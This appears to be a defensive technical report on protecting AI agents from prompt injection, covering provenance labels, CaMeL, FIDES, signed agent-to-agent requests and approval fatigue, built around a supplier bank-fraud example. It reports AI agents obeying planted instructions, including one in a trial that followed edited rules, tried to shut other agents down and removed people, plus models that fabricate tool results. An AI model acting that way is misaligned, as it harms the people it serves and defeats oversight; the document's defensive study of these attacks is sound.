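Suppose the label on an item x has two parts. S(x) is the set of sources it came from, and t(x) is its level of trust, which is 1 for trusted and 0 for untrusted. When a program or a model produces a new item z from x₁ to xₙ, two rules apply:

- S(z) = S(x₁) ∪ … ∪ S(xₙ), so the new item keeps every source of every input.
- t(z) = min(t(x₁), …, t(xₙ)), so the new item is only as trusted as its least trusted input.

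*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses equivalent rules and adds one for secrecy. Each item also carries a list of people who may read it, and a derived item keeps only the readers that all its inputs share. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Priya emails Alex a preview of the quarterly sales. Alex also has an unanswered email from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet. If Alex's assistant reads both emails before drafting a reply to Marco, only Alex may read the draft, so the software won't send it without asking.

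A policy sets conditions on labels. For a tool call, it sets one condition for each argument and another for the decision to make the call. The decision needs its own condition because a model that has just read a hostile email might choose to make a payment, even if every argument in the payment comes from a trusted record. Costa and colleagues give the decision the combined label of everything in the model's context when it wrote the call.

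A payment policy for the finance manager's assistant might have these conditions:

- The account number must be trusted, and its only source must be an entry that staff have verified.
- The amount may come from an email if it matches the purchase order.
- The decision to pay must come from the manager's request or from a plan the assistant made before reading any outside text.

### The supplier's account number, step by step

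Suppose the firm relies on labels and lets the assistant edit supplier records. The purchase order is trusted and the email is not. The thief's account number then collects these labels:

| Step | Item | Sources | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The email arrives | Account number in the message | Supplier's email | 0 |
| 2. The assistant summarises the email together with the purchase order | Account number in the summary | Supplier's email, purchase order | 0 |
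| 3. The assistant updates the supplier record from the summary | Account number on file | Supplier's email, purchase order | 0 |
| 4. The assistant requests a payment to the account on file | Account number in the payment call | Supplier's email, purchase order | 0 |

A DMARC pass makes no difference at step 1, because it authenticates the sender's domain, not the message text. At step 2, the purchase order doesn't make the summary more trustworthy, because the summary takes the lowest trust level among its sources. At step 3, the supplier database has to store the label with the number, and most databases would need an extra field for it.

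The software blocks the payment at step 4 because the number is labeled untrusted and its sources include an email. A rule to pay only accounts on file would have allowed this payment, because the assistant could edit the record. The firm should still not let the assistant edit the record, but the label protects the firm if someone grants that permission by mistake.

If the change is genuine, an employee enters the new account after the usual phone call. That entry gets a new label with the employee as its source and a trust level of 1, and the next payment goes through. Deliberately raising the trust level of data is called endorsement.

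Labels can also show when records agree only because they share a source. If the labels on three matching records all list the same email as the source of the account number, software can count the records as one piece of evidence.

### Where a careless design loses the label

The summary at step 2 is the first weak point. A model rewrites what it reads, so the summary may share no sentence with the email, and the account number may have lost its spaces. If the software labels only text that it can match to the original, it will treat the summary as the assistant's own words. The number then reaches the supplier record with no sign that it came from an email. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) identifies this loss of labels through paraphrase as an open research problem. The safe rule is to give a model's output the combined label of everything the model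 read.

Memory is the second weak point. Suppose the assistant saves a note on Monday that the supplier has changed banks, along with the new account number. On Friday, in a new session, a memory tool returns the note as plain text. If the design doesn't save source labels with notes, nothing in Friday's context shows that the account number came from an email, so there is no basis for blocking the payment.

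The outcome then depends on how the software treats an item with no label. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). If a developer forgot to label the memory tool, Friday's payment would therefore go through. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that by default treats a source it can't identify as hostile. That default will interrupt more legitimate work, but it is the better choice for payments.

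Memory also needs checks after the assistant has saved something. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding* notes that current defences typically examine a memory entry only when the agent writes it, and recommends version histories, expiry dates and a way to undo changes. Stored labels would make changes easier to undo. If the supplier reports a break-in on Thursday, the firm could search for every note, record and draft that came from that mailbox since the break-in.

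Copying data into a new file can also lose the record of where the data came from. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an auditor to receive only the totals from some supplier invoices. A planted instruction gets the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a new file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

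Their monitor gives each new file the history of everything that went into it, and reports missing evidence as "unknown" instead of assuming the action is safe. It detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations, so tracking of this kind isn't complete in practice. When the researchers also used it to block actions, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3 to 5.0 percent.

Some of the gaps are outside the agent's own software. An agent that can run shell commands might start a program that copies a saved email's contents to another file. *ActPlane* (2026) points out that label systems built into the agent can't track this, and describes a system that tracks files and processes from within the operating system. This system covers more of what the agent does but in less detail, because it labels whole objects such as files, not individual values.

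### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL in 2025. It combines labels with the dual-model pattern, in which a privileged model plans and a quarantined model reads outside text. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, the privileged model writes its plan as a Python program, based on the user's request. For a supplier invoice, the program might look like this:

```
mail = read_mail(sender=supplier)
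details = ask_quarantined_model(mail, "invoice number, amount, account")
pay(account=details.account, amount=details.amount)
```

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a special interpreter that runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before every tool call. Because the interpreter runs the second line itself, it can label `details` as coming from `mail`. The label doesn't depend on how the quarantined model worded its answer, so paraphrasing can't remove it. At the third line, the interpreter traces the account number to an email and blocks the payment.

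According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and chat tasks. It completed 77 percent of the tasks with provable security, a figure that Wang, Li and Tian (2026) repeat in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes it as substantially more secure than Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching or filtering the list of tools, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks. The proof covers only the rules in the policy, so if the policy allowed account numbers from email, CaMeL would pay a thief who emailed one and still satisfy the policy.

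The main drawback is inflexibility. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, note that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return. It therefore suits a request to pay today's invoices better than a request to deal with whatever the suppliers have sent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that some Python features, such as exceptions that change the order of execution, make it hard to analyse a program in advance to guarantee where its data will go. A simpler language with limited loops and explicit conditions would allow stronger guarantees.

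### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the assistant choose its next step as it works. The model's context starts out labeled as trusted. When a tool returns less trusted data, FIDES gives the model only a variable name to use in later calls, as in the dual-model pattern. The context stays trusted because the model hasn't read the data, but any argument that uses the variable keeps the data's own label. A policy can therefore require a trusted recipient for a message and still allow untrusted text in the body.

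Sometimes the assistant needs to know what a message contains before deciding what to do. FIDES lets it ask a quarantined model about the variable and limit the answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options. The label records this limit, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject free text. For instance, the assistant could ask whether the supplier's email announces new bank details and start drafting a change if the answer is yes. A thief can influence that answer, but a single yes or no can't contain an account number or an instruction.

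The assistant can also read the variable's full contents. Its whole context then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks any later action that requires a trusted decision.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, using GPT-4o and one fixed style of attack. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary assistant and 21 against FIDES, which hid most outside text from the model even without the checks. With label checks, no attack succeeded against either. These counts exclude cases that the researchers thought the benchmark had scored wrongly.

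The zero was close to guaranteed, because the researchers labelled as untrusted every field that any of the benchmark's attacks used. It shows that the checks work when the labels are right. The more informative result is how much ordinary work the assistants could still do when nobody was attacking them:

| Tasks completed | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
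| Ordinary assistant, label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

On average across the four settings, the unprotected assistant completed 84 percent of tasks and FIDES completed 50 percent. Completion fell sharply in banking because many of the tasks told the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent. Other failures were GPT-4o's mistakes, such as mixing up variable names. Using OpenAI's o1, which is better at reasoning, raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41 to 68 percent. Current models are much more capable than either, so such mistakes probably reduce completion less now, but tasks that the policy forbids would still fail.

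### Fewer approvals

Comparing FIDES with an unprotected assistant also overstates the drawbacks of labels, because few firms would let an unprotected assistant make payments without asking someone first. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted how often each design needed a person's approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an ordinary assistant that asked before every consequential action completed 24.3 percent of AgentDojo's tasks without having to ask, while FIDES, which asked only when a call broke the policy, completed 50.1 percent.

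Kolluri and colleagues then built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES in which the model is given the labels and policies and can plan around them. It completed 59.1 percent of tasks without human approval. With a different model, o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES across the benchmark (19.2 against 36.8) and completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2 percent against 75.7). The researchers assumed that reviewers would stop any attack that reached them, which real reviewers don't always do.

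Part of the saving comes from endorsement. If a harmless email contains ten tasks, PRUDENTIA can ask the user to endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This would be dangerous in the supplier case, because a manager who endorsed the email because it came from a familiar contact would turn the thief's account number into trusted data, and the payment would go through without further approval. A safer design would let users endorse the rest of a message but not bank details, which would still need the phone call.

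### Systems from 2026

Several newer systems check the source of each argument more closely. AuthGraph, described in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026), lists the permitted tools and, for each argument, the tools that may supply its value. It uses only the user's request and the tool catalogue to make this list, before any outside text can interfere, then compares the list with what the agent actually did. For a payment, the list might require the account number to come from the supplier database, so a number taken directly from an email would fail the check.

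Agent-Sentry records the set of sources for each argument and counts how many untrusted retrievals in a row led to a value. It treats two or more as a sign that an attacker has passed an instruction through several documents to hide its origin. A number taken directly from the supplier's email has a count of one and raises no alarm, so Agent-Sentry has to rely on the set of sources to flag it.

*ARGUS* (2026) presents a system that records which parts of the context influenced each action, and checks whether earlier trusted information supports a claim before the agent relies on it. A claim that the supplier has changed banks would have no such support. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a label stays on data until an explicit rule-based check confirms that the task needs the action and the recipient is authorised. The model can point to evidence but can't remove a label by explaining why the data is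 safe, because a hostile email can supply that explanation.

All of these designs depend on recording sources accurately. Some detectors instead infer whether an action is authorised from how strongly a piece of text influenced it. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) cites an experiment by Ahad and colleagues that casts doubt on this approach. In 24 matched cases, they kept the permission, the action and its effect the same and changed only where a required value came from. The influence signal moved towards what an attack looks like in every case, and it moved further than when they removed the authorisation altogether. An invoice amount that properly comes from an email could therefore look like an attack. A firm should decide in advance which values may come from email and have software enforce that decision.

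### When everything becomes untrusted

Untrusted labels tend to spread. If an assistant reads 12 emails into one context and summarizes them, one untrusted email makes the whole summary untrusted, even if the other 11 came from the user's own staff. In Microsoft's framework, one untrusted item makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops it. This is why the ordinary assistant in the FIDES test failed most of its chat tasks once the software enforced labels.

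It helps to track information in smaller units. If the software labels each field of an email separately, the time of arrival can stay trusted even when the body is untrusted. Storing outside text in variables or reducing it to yes-or-no answers keeps most of it out of the model's context. An assistant could also start a fresh context for each supplier.

A riskier remedy is to estimate which inputs affected an answer and ignore the labels of the rest. Wang and colleagues report that one such system, PermissiveIFC, gave the same labels as the strict rule in more than 85 percent of cases. That may be good enough for deciding who can read a meeting summary. For payments, the strict rule is safer, because in the remaining cases the system could ignore the label of an email that affected the payment.

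### Accurate labels on false information

A label shows where a statement came from, not whether it is true. Louck and colleagues tested this with agents that choose software packages. In the description of one package, its publisher falsely wrote that a competing package was no longer being developed. The description contained no instructions, and the publisher was allowed to edit it. The false sentence changed one agent's choice in all 72 test cases, and it succeeded in 50.7 percent of decisions across 13 other agents.

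CaMeL's label for that description would be accurate and would not raise an alarm, because the text came from a legitimate publisher through the normal route. AuthGraph has the same limitation, since a false value can come from the correct database. If a thief's account number were already in the supplier record and the record had no label of its own, AuthGraph would accept the number.

Telling the model who made the claim didn't help either. When Louck and colleagues presented each description as a statement by its publisher, the agent repeated the attribution but still made the wrong choice in all 72 cases. Showing the model a label therefore can't replace software that acts on the label.

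Louck and colleagues propose checking whether a speaker is entitled to make claims about a particular subject. A publisher may describe its own package but may not declare a competitor's package dead. When the check was used to decide which descriptions to edit, it stopped 130 of 131 attacks that had otherwise succeeded and left all 348 honest choices unchanged. It would not stop the supplier's email, because a supplier is entitled to announce its own bank details, and a thief in the supplier's mailbox would appear to have the same right.

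Labels also do little to prevent harm that consists only of text. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email with a hidden instruction to produce an empty summary. The assistant sends the summary to the right person, as the user asked, and breaks no policy. The false priority tasks that Barracuda found in phishing emails would get through in the same way, because FIDES treats a reply to the user as harmless. A firm could allow only trusted content in such replies, but then the assistant couldn't summarise outside mail. It is more practical to mark the summary with its sources and let the user judge it.

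A patient attacker may also infer confidential information from the assistant's actions. If the assistant sends a message only when a confidential figure exceeds a certain amount, anyone who sees whether it was sent learns something about the figure, even if the message doesn't mention it. FIDES controls the data in each call but not what an observer can infer from the sequence of calls. Costa and colleagues accepted this gap because closing it would have blocked too much ordinary work.

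### The work of writing policies

Someone has to decide what every label means and which labels each tool will accept. In Microsoft's experimental gateway for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting assistants to tools, a developer has to define the structure of each new tool's output, write a function that passes labels from its inputs to its results, and write or choose a policy for it. An assistant with 20 tools would need up to 60 of these definitions, functions and policies, and a mistake in any of them could block useful work or let an attack through.

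Tools' existing descriptions can provide some defaults. For example, Microsoft suggests always allowing a tool that only reads data from a closed system, and asking a person to review any tool that can destroy data. A common standard for labels would save more work. In March 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) listed a draft proposal by GitHub and OpenAI for marking trust and sensitivity, prompted by gaps they had found when running the protocol in production.

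Policies also have to allow for legitimate exceptions. If a firm bars account numbers that come from email, it needs another way to pay a one-off contractor who has only sent an emailed invoice. Here too, staff could enter the number themselves after a phone call. A finance assistant could start with strict rules for only two fields, the account number in a payment and the recipient of an outgoing message, and treat anything without a label as untrusted.

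### Do any products use labels?

In April 2026, the answer appeared to be no. Wang and colleagues reviewed 59 academic papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins. These are the numbers of papers and production systems that used each kind of safeguard:

| Safeguard | Papers | Production systems |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on tools, files and networks | 4 | 16 |
| Approval while the agent is running | 5 | 15 |
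| Written policies | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labels on data or tools | 8 | 0 |

The survey relied on public documents and didn't count labels that users can't see, such as the internal data labels in Salesforce's agent platform. Wang and colleagues doubt that the effort of labelling explains the survey's count of zero, because the designs that needed the least labelling hadn't reached products either. They think users find it natural to judge whether an action is risky, but not to think about trust in terms of data sources.

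The survey's count of zero soon needed qualifying. On May 20, Microsoft announced that its Agent Framework, one of the 21 systems surveyed, now included FIDES as an experimental feature. Developers label the data sources, and the software combines the labels and either blocks a call that breaks the policy or sends it to a person for approval. Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding assistant and another of the 21, also has experimental support for labels, but users have to turn it on, and it covers only selected tools from GitHub's own MCP server. That server can label its results as trusted or untrusted. The May version of the server's label package, documented at pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), only defined the labels and left enforcement to a separate service.

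GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs AI agents on software projects, uses trust levels to limit what an agent may read. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the level of a piece of content depends on its author's relationship to the project and on whether a maintainer has approved it. Code merged into the main branch ranks highest, and a comment from a stranger ranks near the bottom. The software removes anything below the chosen level before the agent reads it. Public projects have a minimum level by default, which normally admits content from owners, members and collaborators. Private projects have no minimum unless someone sets one.

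Some products now use trust labels, although the two confirmed changes among the 21 surveyed systems are experimental. The developer or the server usually assigns the labels, and this may be how they reach ordinary users, who would not have to learn the theory. GitHub can derive a trust level from an account's role, and a maintainer can raise it with an approval tag or, if the project enables the feature, a thumbs-up. An email assistant could automatically mark every message body as untrusted and show the user a source only when it affects a decision.

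GitHub's system also has the weakness that makes the supplier's email difficult to handle. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the system gives the attacker's comments the maintainer's trust level. The system tracks private data but doesn't yet stop an agent from leaking it to another project, so GitHub relies on network limits and restrictions on the agent's output to contain the damage.

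## Checking requests from other agents

Provenance labels protect a payment only if they stay with the request. The finance manager's assistant and the payments agent run on separate systems. If those systems don't exchange labels, a request to pay an invoice won't show that the account number came from a supplier's email.

### How a request changes on the way

Suppose the manager told the assistant to deal with routine supplier mail, and the thief then emailed to ask for payment of invoice 4471 to a new account. The assistant might write to the payments agent: "Please pay invoice 4471, $8,200, to the account below. The supplier has confirmed its new details and finance has approved."

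The request now presents the manager's general instruction as approval of a specific payment. It omits that the account number came from the email, and it states the email's claim about the new bank as fact. If the payments agent pays and reports the payment to a bookkeeping agent, the bookkeeping agent receives the false account number as part of a completed transaction.

A careless summary is enough to cause these problems, even if the assistant isn't malicious. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, adds that language models sometimes report tool results that never happened, so even when nobody has attacked an assistant, its report of its own work is weak evidence of what it did.

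*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring every message between agents for qualities such as accuracy, consistency, relevance and clarity, and filtering out those that score badly. This may catch a confused or contradictory message, but the request to pay invoice 4471 is clear, consistent and relevant, and the receiving model cannot tell from the text whether the account belongs to the supplier.

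### The July 2025 experiment

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether agents would install malware on a computer when another agent asked. They used 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and delivered the harmful command by three routes:

| Route | Models that ran the command at least once |
|---|---|
| Typed directly to the agent | 17 of 18 |
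| Hidden in a document the agent retrieved | 15 of 18 |
| Hidden in a document that one agent read, then passed to a second agent | 18 of 18 |

Llama 4 refused the command when it came directly or from a document, but ran it when a peer agent passed it on.

The researchers tried six versions of the attack up to three times each, and the perfect score comes from counting a model as vulnerable if even one attempt worked. When sent through a peer, one version succeeded on all 18 models and another on only nine.

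Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply weaker safety rules to other agents than to people, but their experiment doesn't fully rule out other explanations. The second agent had standing instructions that other agents would call on it to complete operations, so running a peer's command was its job. It also received the bare command, whereas the direct attacks surrounded the command with pushy, conspicuous wording that may have made refusal more likely. The models are now well over a year old, so the failure rate is better treated as historical than current.

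The results of a follow-up test on three of the models are less dated. When the second agent's only tool checked network connections, none of the three models ran the peer's command, because each passed only the network address to the tool. When the tool was a file-search program that could also start other programs, all three ran the command. A narrow tool therefore protected the receiving agent even though its model was easily fooled, but only if the tool could do no more than it appeared to.

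### How a displayed name shifts authority

In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (September 2026), Mao, Qian and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Their benchmark, TrustFork, gives an orchestrator (an agent that assigns work and combines the results) four subagents. One has a risky goal, such as following instructions planted in a web page, and the other three serve the user. The orchestrator can't change files itself, so it has to choose a subagent to make each change.

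The orchestrator may see a label for each subagent, stating its model, its performance tier or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's model family. The researchers could falsify these labels. They analysed 27,826 runs across 16 combinations of model and framework.

In the main set of eight combinations, orchestrators obtained the risky subagent's answer in 25.9 percent of tasks when the family labels were true and 74.6 percent when they were reversed. The gap was smaller for the system's final action, which the risky answer determined in 18.1 percent of tasks with true labels and 25.3 percent with reversed ones. In the researchers' examples, the set of models behind the labels also changed, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

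Even when another subagent contradicted the risky answer, orchestrators acted on it 72.0 percent of the time, averaged over the 16 combinations. In the main set, the rate was 48.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100 percent for Kimi K2.6, although Kimi K2.6 had one of the lowest scores for final harm. An orchestrator can therefore trust the wrong subagent without causing much harm, and testing only outcomes would not reveal the mistake.

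Asking more agents brought only a limited improvement. Consulting all four subagents cut the adoption of unsafe advice from 63.8 to 33.5 percent, but the share of tasks in which the risk spread fell by only about five percentage points. The extra answers included both more support for the risky advice and more objections to it.

Mao and colleagues also tried three defences with one model, MiniMax M3. These are the scores for harm at the end of the task, where higher is worse:

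| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Hide the labels | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Prove the labels genuine | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Check automatically before acting | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

Hiding the labels did best across all the researchers' measures, improving 20 of 24 comparisons, but it reduced final harm in only one of the three frameworks. Proving the labels genuine increased final harm in all three, though barely in OpenClaw. The researchers think this is because proof makes a label more persuasive. A certificate can show that a subagent runs a respected model, but not what the subagent has read or whose instructions it is following.

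Authentication is still useful because software has to identify the agent making a request before it can look up what that agent is allowed to request. But the model that assesses whether the request is credible may do so more accurately if it isn't shown the agent's brand name.

### Bad practice and warnings spread the same way

In *Agents of Chaos*, the two-week trial of OpenClaw assistants, a researcher who did not own the assistant Ash persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in certain ways. Shapira and colleagues report that Ash followed the new rules, tried to get other agents to shut down, and removed people from the server. Ash also sent the link to another agent, Jarvis, without being asked, which gave the researcher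 a possible route to a second assistant.

The agents also shared useful knowledge. Doug taught Mira how to download research papers, and the two worked out why Doug's method failed on Mira's machine. Later, a researcher asked each of them to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. When they discussed the requests, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was using the same pattern on both of them. Mira then adopted the stricter policy and asked their owner for guidance.

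But an agent can't assume a warning is true. The false accusation that Ash emailed to its mailing list was also a warning. The impostor behind it had told Ash to get other agents to publish it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Only an unrelated account suspension kept Ash from posting there.

A peer's warning should be able to make an agent more cautious, but it should never give anyone more authority. The payments agent could hold a payment because a peer reported a hijacked mailbox, but it shouldn't pay a different account just because that peer said to. A false warning can still delay legitimate payments, so a person has to review the holds.

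Some attempts to spread instructions failed. One researcher asked an agent to post a fake system update with hidden instructions for other agents. The agent decoded the instructions and refused to post the update. Shapira and colleagues caution that other wording or another model might have produced a different result.

### Messages that spread themselves

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, showed that planted text can spread from agent to agent without further action by the attacker. They tested three open-source agent frameworks in isolated environments. An attacker's account sent one message to a channel that an agent read. The agent saved a version of the message in a file that its software reloads on a schedule, such as a task list. When the software reloaded the file into the model's context, the agent sent the instructions to a shared channel, where the next agent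 read them.

The text spread through chains of three agents in every framework and through a chain that crossed from one framework to another. It also spread from an agent that could only handle files and messages to one that could run commands, which then used that ability to do what the attacker wanted. The payments agent is in a similar position, because it can move money at the request of an assistant that reads strangers' mail.

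Every attack worked in the researchers' model comparison, which covered only two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers withheld the framework names and the attack text while the developers worked on fixes. The results show that such a chain is possible but don't measure how often one would form among current assistants.

An agent whose permission to send messages was removed still saved the planted text but didn't spread it, while one that lost permission to write files spread the text but didn't save it.

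Zha and Wang propose a defence that uses labels like those in information-flow control. While the agent can still take high-risk actions, software refuses to reload any file that outside text has influenced. If the agent has to read outside text, it loses those powers until a separate procedure restores them. The defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated on the framework where they tested it. They also prove that it stops persistent spread if the software detects every relevant read and labels everything the agent writes after reading outside text.

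An email assistant reads outside text all day, so under a strict version of this rule it could send very little. A practical compromise is to let it keep sending requests to the payments agent, as long as they contain no free text and only a few fixed fields, like those of Alhindi's parser.

### Who is asking, and on whose authority

The payments agent's software should first authenticate the peer as it would a person, by checking that the message is signed and that the sender is in the register of known senders. A model that relies on the conversation alone can misjudge who is speaking. In one *Agents of Chaos* case, an agent mistook its own earlier posts in a shared channel for those of a second copy of itself.

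Next, the software needs a record of what the user authorised. The assistant's software should attach the manager's original instruction word for word instead of letting the model summarise it. Anyone who reads "deal with routine supplier mail" beside a request to pay a new account can see that the manager never mentioned bank details.

The original wording is too vague for software to enforce, so the request also needs explicit permissions. Each agent in a chain may pass on some or all of the authority it received, but never more. If P₀ is the set of actions the user approved and Pᵢ is the set that the i-th agent may request, then

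P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Pₙ.

However long the chain is, the last agent can't request anything the user didn't approve.

Suppose the manager approves invoice payments of up to $10,000 each, to accounts on file, until five o'clock. The assistant can give the payments agent permission to pay up to $8,200 for invoice 4471 to the account on file within the next hour. It can't raise the limit to $12,000 or extend the deadline to tomorrow. It also can't drop the condition about accounts on file, even if it lowers the amount, because software has to compare every condition separately.

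In Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), published in October 2026, each chain of permissions starts with a named person who approved its exact terms. No agent holds a signing key. A separate service checks that each new permission is no broader than the last before signing it, and the receiver checks the whole chain again.

The first permission lasts at most 24 hours, so a daily payment run would need a new approval each day. Nobody can revoke a permission before it expires. The narrowing rule also doesn't stop a fooled assistant from misusing the authority it has. If the manager's permission left out the condition about accounts on file, the assistant could pass on permission to pay the thief without breaking the rule.

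### Evidence for what a peer claims

A request often comes with claims about what has already happened. In Ghosh's example, one agent asks another to refund $120 on an order. The first agent claims that Alice approved refunds of up to $200, that the refund software passed its tests, and that it fetched the order from the right server.

A signature can show which agent made the claims in a request, but not whether they are true. If planted text has misled the sending agent, that agent may sign a false claim without detecting the error, and the signature will still be valid.

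PCM therefore requires evidence that the sending agent didn't write:

1. The agent's tool calls go through a separate signing service, which records them in a log that the agent can't alter. For important calls, another program runs the tool and reports the result itself.
2. The agent attaches the log records that support its claims, and the service signs the whole message.
3. The receiver's software checks the signatures and records, then marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed.

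A claim supported only by the agent's own report stays unproven. The receiver can still read it, but shouldn't act on it as fact.

Approvals need particular care because an agent chooses the names of its own tool calls. It could name a harmless file read "refund-81-approved", get Alice to approve that, and then cite her approval. PCM traces the approval back to the tool call Alice was actually asked about. In the first round of testing, a receiver still accepted approval of a $5 refund as support for a $50 one, so Ghosh added a check that the approval covers the current request.

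The final benchmark had 926 messages, 712 of them false in some way. These are the numbers of false messages that receivers accepted:

| What the receiver checks | False messages accepted |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond plain A2A, a common protocol for messages between agents | 712 |
| The signing service's signature only | 643 |
| AP2, a protocol that records who authorised a purchase | 504 |
| PCM | 10 |

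AP2 did best among the six existing protocols that Ghosh modelled from their specifications. It caught most false claims of authority but none about tests, servers or files, which it doesn't cover. Ghosh designed PCM, its software and the benchmark, so the figures are better evidence that PCM works as intended than of how it would fare against an outsider's attacks. PCM also missed two of the four targets set in advance, which were to accept no false messages and to prove at least 99 percent of honest claims that had proper evidence. It proved 97.4 percent of those claims.

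All ten errors involved evidence that was real but out of date. In five, the sender cited tests that a program had passed before a code change but failed afterward. A receiver can reduce this risk by setting a maximum age for evidence and rejecting anything older than the last known change. For example, a record that an employee verified a supplier's account in March shouldn't support a payment in June if the account changed in May.

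PCM can prove that an employee approved a payment to a bank account, but not that the account belongs to the supplier. The proof would be equally valid if the thief had deceived the employee, so the phone call to the supplier is still necessary.

### When a peer's request needs confirmation

By default, an assistant shouldn't take a consequential action at another agent's request until a person or a separate checker confirms it. The exception is an action whose terms the user has already approved and software can verify. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of payment agents, describes a similar arrangement, in which the agent makes pre-approved types of payment within strict limits and people approve the exceptions.

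The support for having a person confirm a peer agent's request is inferred, because none of the experiments above measured how much harm this review prevents. PCM's benchmark tested whether software can verify an approval, not whether people approve the right things.

TrustFork provides the best indirect evidence for checking before acting. Among tasks where all four subagents answered and at least one answer was contradicted, the risk spread in 13.4 percent when the orchestrator corrected its decision before the first action and in 56.5 percent when it did so later. Once a harmful action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1 percent of cases. However, the tasks with early corrections may have been easier. TrustFork's own check before action was automatic and had mixed results, and people also make mistakes when approving requests.

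The following rules are a reasonable starting point:

| Kind of request | Example for the payments agent | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read something the peer may see | Report whether an invoice has been paid | Carry it out |
| Make the system more cautious | Hold a payment | Carry it out, but only a person can release the hold |
| Act within terms the user approved | Pay an invoice under the limit to a long-standing account on file | Carry it out and record it |
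| Go beyond those terms | Pay above the limit or after the permission expires | Ask the manager |
| Rely on an unproven approval | Pay because "finance has approved" | Ask the person who supposedly approved |
| Rely on a recent change | Make the first payment to a changed account | Ask an employee, who checks that someone has called the supplier's old number |
| Change who can act or receive money | Add an account, raise a limit or register a new agent | Refuse, and leave the change to authorised staff |

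The request to pay invoice 4471 would go through the checks like this:

1. The signature is valid, and the register allows the assistant to request payments. The payments agent's software continues to the next check.
2. The manager's permission covers $8,200 but only for accounts on file. The new account isn't on file, so the software blocks the payment.
3. No record supports the statements that the supplier confirmed its details and finance approved. The software marks both as unproven. It doesn't ask the assistant whether they are true, because the assistant would be vouching for its own message.
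4. The software sends the case to an employee, with the manager's original instruction and the supplier's email, for the usual phone call.

If the supplier confirms the change, the employee enters the account and the assistant submits a new request. An employee must still confirm the first payment to that account, but can now rely on the recorded call. If the supplier knows nothing about a new bank, the firm knows someone is impersonating its contact, and the payments agent can hold every other request from the same email thread.

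## When to ask for confirmation, and whom

An employee must confirm the first payment to a changed account before it is sent. This protects the firm only if the employee would refuse a bad payment, but people who approve an assistant's actions all day mostly say yes. Designers therefore have to choose which actions require confirmation and whom to ask.

### How often people stop a dangerous command

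Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, used to ask its user before running most commands. In auto mode, a classifier (here, a separate model that allows or blocks each action) decides instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test comparing the two. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

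The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. People blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Security researchers call this decline approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts after seeing many harmless ones. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because the testers who clicked through prompts fastest would also have seen the most prompts.

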